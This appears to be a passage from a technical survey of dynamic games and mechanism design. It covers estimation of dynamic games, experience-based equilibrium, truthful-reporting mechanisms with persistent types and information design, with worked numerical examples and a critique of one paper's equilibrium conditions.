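For discrete choices, step 1 reverses the earlier formula: q_i(x,a) − q_i(x,a′) = ln P_i(a|x) − ln P_i(a′|x). A firm that enters 80% of the time must value entry ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than staying out, before shocks. The method also covers continuous choices such as investment, if a single shock always pushes the choice in the same direction. A firm whose shock is at the 90th percentile then makes the investment at the 90th percentile of those observed in that state.

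Simulating again for every trial value of κ would be slow. But if current payoffs are linear in κ, discounted sums of them are too:

J_i(x; π, κ) = W_i(x; π) · κ.

For each parameter, W_i contains the expected discounted sum of the quantity that parameter multiplies. For an entry cost, this is the expected discounted number of future entries. W_i doesn't depend on κ, so the researcher simulates each strategy once and then only multiplies and adds for each value of κ.

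A manager can run a machine of age s for one more period at a cost of κ_1·s or replace it at a cost of κ_2. If the manager replaces it, the next period starts with a machine of age 1. There are no shocks and δ = 0.9. The manager always replaces the machine at age 3. The table compares this policy with replacing the machine one period earlier or later, starting from age 1.

| Replace at age | W for κ_1 | W for κ_2 | Value if κ_1 = 1, κ_2 = 4 | Value if κ_1 = 1, κ_2 = 7 |
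|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.26 | −4.74 | −24.21 | −38.42 |
| 3 (observed) | −10.33 | −2.99 | −22.29 | −31.25 |
| 4 | −15.21 | −2.12 | −23.69 | −30.05 |

A replacement cost of 4 is consistent with the manager's behaviour, but at 7 it would have been better to wait until age 4. The two inequalities together say that

2.90·κ_1 ≤ κ_2 ≤ 5.61·κ_1.

So the data don't determine κ_2 exactly even if κ_1 is known, and multiplying both costs by ten wouldn't change the manager's choices. Shocks help with the first problem by making choices vary at a given age, so that the frequency of replacement gives information about the costs. They help with the second because the known size of the shocks sets a scale for the costs.

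Bajari and colleagues ran simulations of such a model with shocks, true costs of 1 and 4, and machines up to age 5. With 400 observations, the average estimates were 1.00 and 4.02, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.53. With 50 observations, the averages were 0.89 and 3.57, and the standard deviation of the second estimate was 2.35. This problem has one decision maker and five states, so it is much easier than the five-firm game in which the other two-step estimator did so badly. In both methods, errors from the first step carry over to the second.

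### What the data cannot identify

If several values of κ satisfy the inequalities, Bajari and colleagues report the whole set. When the value functions are linear in κ, linear programming gives the smallest and largest possible value of each parameter. Narrowing the set to one point without assuming a functional form requires a variable that directly affects some firms' profits but not others'. For example, a rival's distance from its warehouse may change how often the rival enters without directly affecting firm i's profit. Firm i's response to that distance then shows how much the rival's entry reduces firm i's profit. If every variable affected all firms directly, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of a rival's entry from the effect of whatever made the rival enter.

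Strategies also can't be estimated directly in states that never occur. If firms avoid a price war because they all know it would be ruinous, the data contain no price wars from which to estimate the losses. The researcher can extrapolate strategies to unobserved states by assuming a functional form, or omit the inequalities that involve those states.

Other equilibria of the estimated game don't affect the second step, because the first step recovers the one that firms actually played. Pooling markets to estimate strategies still requires firms to play the same equilibrium in every market. With long records for each market, the researcher can estimate strategies separately and pool only the inequalities, which allows the equilibrium to differ across markets.

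Because of the shocks, the researcher also has to assume what firms know about each other. *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) relaxes this assumption for a standard class of dynamic games. It uses one-shot deviation conditions as the constraints of an estimation problem like Su and Judd's, but the estimates remain valid even if the researcher is wrong about the firms' information.

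### Persistent private information

If a firm stays in a market because its hidden costs are always low, a researcher whose model redraws private shocks each period may wrongly attribute the firm's persistence to a high cost of re-entry. Allowing types to persist avoids this error, but the model must then include firms' beliefs about their rivals, which the researcher can't observe.

*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information: A Framework for Empirical Work* (Fershtman and Pakes, 2012) replaces players' beliefs about types with their experience of past play. In the recursion for Q_i, beliefs matter only because they help predict player i's payoff and what i will know next period. A player who has often been in the same situation can predict both from past outcomes. Suppose people played the entry game many times, with new types each time, and could look up earlier results. Among entrants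 with signal l who entered after a fight, half would have gained 1 and half would have lost 1. A new entrant could learn from these results that entry is worth zero without working out that the incumbent is tough with probability ½.

Let h now be a finite summary of the public history. An experience-based equilibrium consists of strategies, action values Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) and a recurrent set, a set of situations that play never leaves and keeps revisiting. In these situations, players choose the action with the highest Q_i, and for that action

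Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) = ū_i(h,θ_i,a_i) + δ Σ_{h′,θ_i′} p(h′,θ_i′|h,θ_i,a_i) · max over a′ of Q_i(h′,θ_i′,a′),

where ū_i is the average payoff and p the frequency with which each next situation follows, both from actual play. The restricted version of the concept requires this equation for every action, including those the player never takes. To evaluate those, players must be able to work out what a different action would have earned and led to.

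The table shows how much less this demands than perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

| Situation and action | Experience-based | Restricted version | Perfect Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, chosen action | Value matches experience | Value matches experience | Value follows from beliefs and strategies |
| Recurrent, another action that can't lead outside the recurrent set | Must only seem no better | Value matches experience | Value follows from beliefs and strategies |
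| Recurrent, another action that may lead outside | Must only seem no better | Value may rest on a mistaken idea of what lies outside | Value follows from beliefs and strategies |
| Not recurrent | No condition | No condition | Behaviour must be optimal given beliefs |

A firm may therefore never cut its price because it expects retaliation that would not come. Fershtman and Pakes acknowledge that the unrestricted concept is so weak that suitable values can justify any strategies. The restricted version rules out many of these, but mistaken fears can survive wherever an action would lead to unfamiliar situations. Pakes (2016), in *Methodological Issues in Analyzing Market Dynamics*, describes a further condition by Asker, Fershtman, Jeon and Pakes called boundary consistency, which requires players to judge the consequences of such actions correctly too.

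The approach suits firms with a long and fairly stable history to learn from. Pakes reports on a study of British power companies that began bidding in November 2005 in a new market for keeping the grid's frequency stable. Simple learning models could not explain the early bids, but bids eventually settled into what looked like an equilibrium. Small changes in the market after that prompted little new experimentation.

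### Learning the values and testing them

A computer can find a restricted equilibrium by imitating this learning. It stores a value for each situation and action, lets every player take the action with the highest value, and draws the outcome. It then calculates what each action would have earned, given what the rivals did, and averages the result into the stored value. If a value of 5 is the average of nine earlier results and the next result is 8, the new value is (9 × 5 + 8)/10 = 5.3. Only recurrent situations need accurate values. In the problems Pakes has studied, the number of recurrent situations grew at most linearly with the number of state variables.

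No proof guarantees that this procedure converges when players' interests aren't opposed, so Fershtman and Pakes test the result. They hold the stored values fixed, simulate a long new path, and compare each value with the average of the simulated ones. Part of the difference is sampling noise, which they subtract:

squared bias = mean squared error − sampling variance.

For instance, if the mean squared error is 0.0009 and the sampling variance is 0.0004, both relative to the squared value, the remaining 0.0005 corresponds to a bias of about 2.2%. The test weights situations by how often they occur, so it ignores off-path gaps. This is acceptable for experience-based equilibrium, which imposes no conditions off path, but would be a mistake when checking a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

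### Estimating payoffs when types persist

Fershtman and Pakes apply the concept to power companies that decide when to maintain generators whose condition only the owner knows. They assume payoffs and compute equilibria. To estimate payoffs instead, Pakes proposes using the fact that rivals can't see a player's type. Suppose two types, θ_i and θ_i′, choose different actions after the same public history. Type θ_i could have taken the other type's action, and rivals would have responded as they do to θ_i′. This response appears in the data if the situation recurs.

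The researcher simulates what would have followed until the simulated path meets the actual one, say after τ periods. Later payoffs are the same on both paths and cancel, which leaves

E[ Σ_{t=0}^{τ−1} δ^t · (actual payoff − simulated payoff) ] ≥ 0.

Suppose an owner shuts down a generator for maintenance at an unknown cost κ, while an owner whose generator was in better condition would have kept it running. Apart from κ, running it would have earned 3 more this period but 8 less in the next, with no difference in payoffs after that. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the decision to shut down implies −κ − 3 + 0.9 × 8 ≥ 0, so κ is at most 4.2. Decisions against maintenance provide lower bounds on κ. In practice, these payoff differences are averages over many decisions.

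This method doesn't require estimating beliefs or the whole strategy, but the researcher has to decide what information firms act on. Pakes suggests asking managers about this and checking whether the model's prediction errors are correlated with earlier data. If they are, firms are probably using something that the model leaves out.

Observed play also helps select among the many experience-based equilibria, because it shows what firms do in recurrent situations. It is less useful for predicting the effects of a new policy, which may also have several equilibria. Pakes suggests starting the learning procedure from the industry's current state and seeing which equilibrium it reaches. The prediction then depends on how firms learn, and real firms may see fewer of each other's results than the algorithm uses.

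## Designing rules and information under the constraints

Insurers, regulators and auction houses can choose the payments, rules or information that players face. The players then act in their own interest, so a plan works only if none of them gains by lying or disobeying. The designer therefore pursues its own goal subject to the players' one-shot inequalities.

### Truthful reports

Suppose a designer asks one player for its current type in every period and then chooses an outcome, such as a payment. If the designer can commit to its rules, then by the revelation principle it loses nothing by considering only rules that make honesty optimal. If the player would lie under some other rules, the designer can change them so that the honest report leads to the outcome the lie would have produced.

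Let x(h,m) be the outcome when the player reports m after history h, which now contains past reports and outcomes. The value of honesty is

V(h,θ) = u(θ,x(h,θ)) + δ Σ_θ′ K(θ′|θ) · V((h,θ),θ′),

and the one-shot constraint is

V(h,θ) ≥ u(θ,x(h,m)) + δ Σ_θ′ K(θ′|θ) · V((h,m),θ′) for every report m.

A player of true type θ who falsely reports m faces the same future rules as an honest player who reports m, but the liar's continuation value still depends on θ.

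For example, an agency supports a client for two periods. The client's need is high or low and stays the same with probability 0.8. Home care is worth 4 per period to a client with high need and 2 to one with low need, and it costs the agency 4.5. There is no discounting. A client who reports low need in period 1 gets 5 in cash and nothing more. A client who reports high need gets care in period 1 and further support in period 2, which can be care again or 3.6 in cash.

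| Support in period 2 after a report of high need | Its value to an honest client | Its value to a client who lied | Total from lying with low need | Total from honesty with low need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care again | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Cash | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5 |

High-need clients who report honestly value the two forms of support equally and get 7.6 in total, compared with the 5 they would get by reporting low need. But a low-need client lies if the later support is cash.

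### One promised value per type

If need in period 2 did not depend on need in period 1, honest clients and liars would expect the same value from any later support. The designer could then summarize the history with one number, the value it has promised the client. With persistent types, the agency can't tell from a promised value of 3.6 alone whether it must provide care or may pay cash.

*A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence* (Phelan and Fernandes, 1999) solves this by adding a "threat keeping" constraint to the usual promise. In the example, the agency promises 3.6 to an honest client and must also keep a liar's value at or below 3. With two types, the agency can equivalently record one promised value for each need the client may have in period 2. These values are 4 and 2 for care, and both are 3.6 for cash.

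Doepke and Townsend (2002), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Hidden Income and Hidden Actions*, use a list of this kind for a person whose income and investment are both hidden. Let w(θ) be the value promised to type θ. After a report m, the designer chooses an outcome x and a new list w′ for next period such that

- w(m) = u(m,x) + δ Σ_θ′ K(θ′|m) · w′(θ′),
- w(θ) ≥ u(θ,x) + δ Σ_θ′ K(θ′|θ) · w′(θ′) for every other type θ.

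The first line ensures that an honest player receives what was promised, and the second deters every other type from reporting m. The state in the designer's Bellman equation is w and m, however long the game has lasted. At the start, the designer picks the list that is best for the designer.

Some lists are impossible to deliver. The agency can't promise 2 to a client with high need and 4 to one with low need, because the high-need client could claim the other's support and get at least 4 from it. The designer therefore has to compute the set of feasible lists along with its value function.

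Hidden actions add many constraints. A person who lies about income can also plan a different investment for each combination of transfer and recommended investment. With two possible investments and ten transfers, there are 2²⁰ such plans, about a million, for each lie. Doepke and Townsend reduce the number of constraints by having the person report income again after the transfer. Someone who lied at first can then tell the truth and receive a recommendation that suits their real income. The designer needs to compare honesty only with lying at first and then following this recommendation, provided that honesty and obedience are optimal from the second report on.

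The care plan is wasteful once period 2 arrives, because the agency could save 0.8 by paying 3.7 in cash instead of providing care, and an honest client would be slightly better off. Phelan's *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms with History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks* notes that optimal mechanisms with persistent private shocks are generally inefficient after the fact in this way. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2012) finds a similar problem for a government that privately observes how valuable public spending is. When shocks to that value persist, the rule that is best at the outset is not the one the designer would choose later.

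The agency must therefore commit to its plan, because clients with low need lie in period 1 if they expect it to switch to cash. A designer who can't commit must also satisfy inequalities ensuring that it never gains by changing the plan.

### When testing one lie is enough

The one-shot principle applies to reports as to other actions, but the constraints must hold for every current type after every past report, true or false. If types follow a Markov process, a past lie doesn't affect what the player knows about the future once the player learns their new type. The player is in the same position as an honest one with the same type and the same record of reports. Doepke and Townsend assume that every income has positive probability whatever the person did before, so constraints for honest histories also cover everyone who has lied.

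This shortcut fails when types are fixed. Suppose the client's need never changes. In each of two periods, a client who reports high need receives care and one who reports low need receives 1.5 in cash, but a client who contradicts an earlier report gets nothing.

| Reports of a client with low need | Total value |
|---|---|
| Low, low | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
| High, low | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| High, high | 2 + 2 = 4 |

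A client cannot profit by lying once and then reporting honestly, but gains 1 by lying twice. A test that assumes honesty after the first lie misses this because it omits the constraint for a low-need client who has already reported high need. That client gets 2 from repeating the lie and 0 from reporting honestly.

Hidden actions can cause the same failure when the player is uncertain about something. Suppose a project is good with probability ½. Work succeeds with probability 0.8 if the project is good and never if it is bad, and shirking always fails. After a failure, a manager who expected work believes that the project is good with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. A worker who secretly shirked has learned nothing and still believes ½. The manager may then recommend giving up when this worker would rather continue. A test that assumes the worker obeys after the first deviation can therefore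 miss a longer deviation.

In *Mechanism Design with Moral Hazard*, Kwon (2017) gives two conditions under which the simpler test is enough. The first is that players observe the payoff-relevant state, and past actions affect neither the current outcome probabilities nor how the state changes. A corollary covers Markov states that players observe, including states that their actions influence. The second condition allows players to be uncertain about the state, but it requires deviations to shift beliefs in a consistent direction and the gain from a higher action to grow with the state. Kwon reports that many existing models satisfy it. In other cases, the designer must test deviations over several periods.

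### Continuous types

With a continuum of types, the designer can't list a promised value for each one. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, instead describe how the player's value changes with its current type. If honesty is optimal, small lies have no first-order effect on the player's payoff. The slope of V therefore comes only from the effect of the type itself on present and future payoffs:

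dV/dθ_0 = E[ Σ_t δ^t · I_t · ∂u_t/∂θ_t ].

Here I_t is the impulse response, the effect of a small change in today's type on the type t periods later. Suppose a buyer's valuation follows θ_{t+1} = ρθ_t + ε, where ε is independent noise. Then I_t = ρ^t. If the buyer gets one unit every period and δ = 0.9, the slope is 1/(1 − 0.9ρ). This is 1 when types are independent over time, 3.57 when ρ = 0.8 and 10 when types are fixed.

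The slope determines how much the seller must leave to buyers to keep them honest. Suppose the first valuation θ_0 is uniform between 0 and 1, the seller has no costs, and the lowest type gets a payoff of zero. Integrating the slope over types shows that one unit sold in period t adds

θ_t − ρ^t · (1 − θ_0)

to the seller's expected revenue, before discounting. The second term is the part that the seller can't collect. With ρ = 0.8, a buyer who starts at θ_0 = 0.4 gets nothing in the first period, because 0.4 is less than 0.6. The threshold for a sale then falls to 0.48 in the next period and to about 0.20 after five. As θ_0 becomes less informative about the current valuation, the seller has less reason to withhold the good.

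The slope formula is necessary for honesty but not sufficient, since a buyer may still gain from a large lie. Let D(m,s) be the slope of the buyer's payoff at true type s when he reports m now and tells the truth later. A buyer of type θ who reports a lower type m earns V(m) plus the integral of D(m,s) over s from m to θ, while an honest buyer earns V(m) plus the integral of D(s,s) over the same range. If D rises with the report, honesty is at least as good, and the same argument covers reports above θ. In the example, D rises with the report because a higher first report lowers the later thresholds.

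This argument assumes that later reports are honest and relies on a one-stage-deviation principle, which Pavan and colleagues prove in a supplement. For Markov types, they characterise the allocation rules that a designer can implement in perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They apply the results to sales of goods whose value buyers learn through use.

### Recommended actions

A designer who controls information rather than payments can privately recommend an action to each player. More detailed messages achieve nothing extra, because the designer can replace each message by the action it would lead to. Let k_i be everything player i knew before the recommendation a_i, including its type and past recommendations. The obedience constraint is

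E[ u_i(θ,a_i,a_-i) + δV_i(k_i′) | k_i,a_i ] ≥ E[ u_i(θ,a_i′,a_-i) + δV_i(k_i″) | k_i,a_i ] for every other action a_i′,

where k_i′ is what the player knows next period after obeying and k_i″ what it knows after choosing a_i′. Both sides condition on the recommendation a_i, because it tells the player something about the others' types and actions even if the player ignores it. In one-period games, the outcomes that satisfy such constraints are the Bayes correlated equilibria of Bergemann and Morris. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, extend this concept to games with several stages.

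With several stages, the designer can punish disobedience by withholding information later. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (Tang and Subramanian, 2024) gives an extreme two-period example. The state is drawn afresh each period and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A principal sees it, but a receiver doesn't. Two actions suit each state, and both players lose 1,000 from either of the other two. In period 1, the principal gets 1.01 from one suitable action and 1 from the other, while the receiver gets 1 and 500 respectively. In period 2, both players get 1.01 or 1 from the suitable actions.

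The principal reveals the first state and threatens to reveal nothing in period 2 unless the receiver takes the principal's preferred action. The receiver gets 1 + 1.01 = 2.01 by obeying. If it disobeys, it gets 500 now but has to guess in period 2, for a total of 500 + ½ × 1.01 − ½ × 1,000 = 0.505, so it obeys. Carrying out the threat would lower the principal's payoff by about 500 in period 2, while the gain it protects is only 0.01, so the receiver wouldn't believe the threat unless the principal had committed to the whole plan.

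### Choosing one experiment at a time

Tang and Subramanian therefore study a "signal picking game" in which the principal commits only within the current period. Neither player observes the state directly. In each period the principal chooses an experiment, both players see its design and result, and the receiver acts. The public belief b about the state is thus strategy-independent. The principal can choose an experiment that splits b into any finite set of new beliefs whose average is b.

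Call the principal A and the receiver B. Each backward step has three parts:

1. For every belief and action, compute Q_A and Q_B as the expected current payoff plus next period's value at the belief that follows.
2. Let the receiver take the action with the highest Q_B, choosing the principal's favourite in a tie. Call the resulting values v_A(b) and v_B(b).
3. Split b into beliefs b_1, b_2, … with probabilities λ_1, λ_2, … so that Σ λ_k·v_A(b_k) is as large as possible. This sum is V_A(b), and V_B(b) is Σ λ_k·v_B(b_k) for the same split.

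Unlike the decompositions for signalling games, this one always has a solution. The function v_A still jumps where the receiver changes its action, but splitting beliefs removes the jumps because V_A is the smallest concave function on or above v_A. In the last period, the payoffs are linear in b and the receiver has finitely many actions, so v_A consists of finitely many linear pieces, and V_A is continuous and piecewise linear. Tang and Subramanian show that the principal can choose its splits consistently across beliefs, which makes V_B continuous and piecewise linear too. An action changes the belief linearly, so the earlier period has the same structure and the same argument applies.

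In one of their examples, a receiver watches for a change in a system. Let b be the probability that no change has happened yet. In each period a change occurs with probability 0.2 and is permanent. The receiver loses 1 for declaring a change too early, which ends the game, and 0.1 for each period of waiting after a change. The principal gets 1 in each period the receiver waits.

In the last period, the receiver's expected loss is 0.1(1 − b) from waiting and b from declaring a change, so it waits if b is at least 1/11. If b is 0.05, the principal can choose an experiment that sometimes reveals a change and otherwise raises b to 1/11. The belief rises to 1/11 with probability 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, so the experiment raises V_A from 0 to 0.55. In general, V_A(b) = min(1, 11b). For b below 1/11, the receiver's value is −b, the same as if it had declared a change without any information.

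One period earlier, waiting also commits the receiver to a further expected loss. At beliefs near the new threshold, waiting is worth −0.1(1 − b) − 0.1(1 − 0.8b), while declaring a change is worth −b. The receiver therefore waits only if b is at least 0.2/1.18, or about 0.17, so the principal must keep the receiver more confident when more of the game remains. In a second example, where the state can change back and forth, the strategies in long games repeat every four periods instead of converging.

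With several receivers, the proof breaks down because their equilibrium can change smoothly with the belief, and V_A is then no longer piecewise linear. Tang and Subramanian also see an obstacle if the players observe a further noisy public signal, because the updated belief isn't a linear function of b. This obstacle seems removable. Suppose a signal y has probability α if no change has happened and β otherwise, so that P(y) = αb + β(1 − b). With V_A(b) = min(1, 11b), the contribution of y to the expected value is

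P(y) · V_A(αb/P(y)) = min( P(y), 11αb ),

which is piecewise linear in b. The division in Bayes' rule cancels, and the same happens for any piecewise linear value function.

### Players who choose their own information

In the model of Zhang and Zhu, the players themselves decide what to learn. In each period, the state s occurs with probability T(s|h), which depends on the last state and actions. Each player picks a signalling rule from a menu, receives a private signal from it and then acts. The signal is the player's type θ_i. For example, the players could be drivers who subscribe to competing traffic services. In the main model, the cost of information depends on the state and the player's action but not directly on the rule chosen.

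The three value functions are J before the signals, V after them and Q after the actions. With τ(θ|s) for the probability of the signals in state s, they satisfy

- J_i(h) = Σ_{s,θ} T(s|h) · τ(θ|s) · V_i(h,θ),
- V_i(h,θ) = Σ_a π(a|θ) · Q_i(h,θ_i,a),
- Q_i(h,θ_i,a) = expected payoff this period + δ Σ_s μ_i(s|θ_i) · J_i(s,a).

Here V_i depends on every player's signals. In equilibrium, each player's actions must be optimal after every signal, and no player can gain by switching to another rule and adjusting their actions to suit it.

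For given signalling rules, Zhang and Zhu use a zero-gap programme like the one described earlier, but weight each gap by the probability of the signals. They add a constraint, labelled (EQ1), which is meant to make the choice of signalling rule optimal:

J_i(h) ≥ Σ_{s,θ_-i} T(s|h) · τ_-i(θ_-i|s) · V_i(h,θ_i,θ_-i) for every signal θ_i that player i may receive.

The paper's method for solving both stages together, called "fixed-point alignment", looks for signalling rules under which the values J that solve the information stage match the values V that solve the action stage. The paper splits this search into a separate problem for each state and history, and derives conditions called local admissibility. By Theorem 2 of the paper, if certain gradients are linearly independent, these conditions hold in equilibrium and only in equilibrium.

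### Testing the information constraint

Suppose there is one player, whose only signalling rule reveals a state worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The player has only one action, so it can't deviate and the outcome is an equilibrium. With no other players, the right-hand side of (EQ1) is V(h,θ_i). Leaving out future periods, J = 0.5 and V is 1 after good news, so (EQ1) requires 0.5 ≥ 1, which is false. If each state is a new draw, future periods add the same δJ to both sides, so the inequality still fails.

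With one player, J is the average of V over the signals, and an average can be at least as large as every value only if all the values are equal. The player chooses only the rule, and chance draws the signal. The constraint would make sense if the player could choose the signal as it chooses an action. Proposition 1, that every equilibrium satisfies the constraints, is therefore false as printed. Its proof omits the derivation of this step as straightforward. Fixed-point alignment uses the same comparison in its constraint for the information stage. Local admissibility requires J to equal V after every signal that can occur, so it also rules out this equilibrium, even though the gradients are independent.

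The conditions can also accept behaviour that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose a player may take a bet that pays 1 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, each with probability ½. The player can first choose between two free signalling rules. One reveals the state by sending "good" or "bad", and the other always sends "bad". A player who picks the uninformative rule and never bets gets J = V = 0. Betting without information would lose 0.5 on average, so every printed constraint holds. But the player could get an expected payoff of 0.5 by choosing the informative rule and betting only after good news.

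Lemma 1 does not cover this deviation because it considers only changes to a player's signalling rule with the player's actions held fixed. A player who never bets after either signal gains nothing from better information alone. The lemma's proof assumes that the value after a given signal does not depend on the player's own rule, but here the signal "bad" means something different under each of the two rules.

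Local admissibility also omits the condition V ≥ Q for actions. It requires only that the probability of an action times its shortfall V − Q be zero, so a player who always takes an action worth 0 when another is worth 1 satisfies it. Theorem 2 therefore fails in both directions, and an algorithm that reaches a locally admissible point has not necessarily found an equilibrium.

The three recursions are unaffected. If the signalling rules are given and (EQ1) is dropped, the zero-gap programme still finds equilibrium actions after all signals that can occur. To make the choice of rule optimal as well, an analyst can replace (EQ1) by one inequality for each rule g on the player's menu:

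J_i(h) ≥ Σ_{θ_i} P(θ_i|h,g) · max over a_i of Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i;g).

P(θ_i|h,g) is the probability of the signal under rule g, and Q_i is now the expected action value given that signal and that rule, averaged over the others' signals and actions. The maximum lets the player adapt its actions to the new information. In the betting example, choosing the uninformative rule now violates the constraint, because 0 is less than ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The informative rule satisfies it, and so does the equilibrium that (EQ1) ruled out. An analyst can avoid the maximum by adding unknowns, as in the earlier linear programme for a best response.
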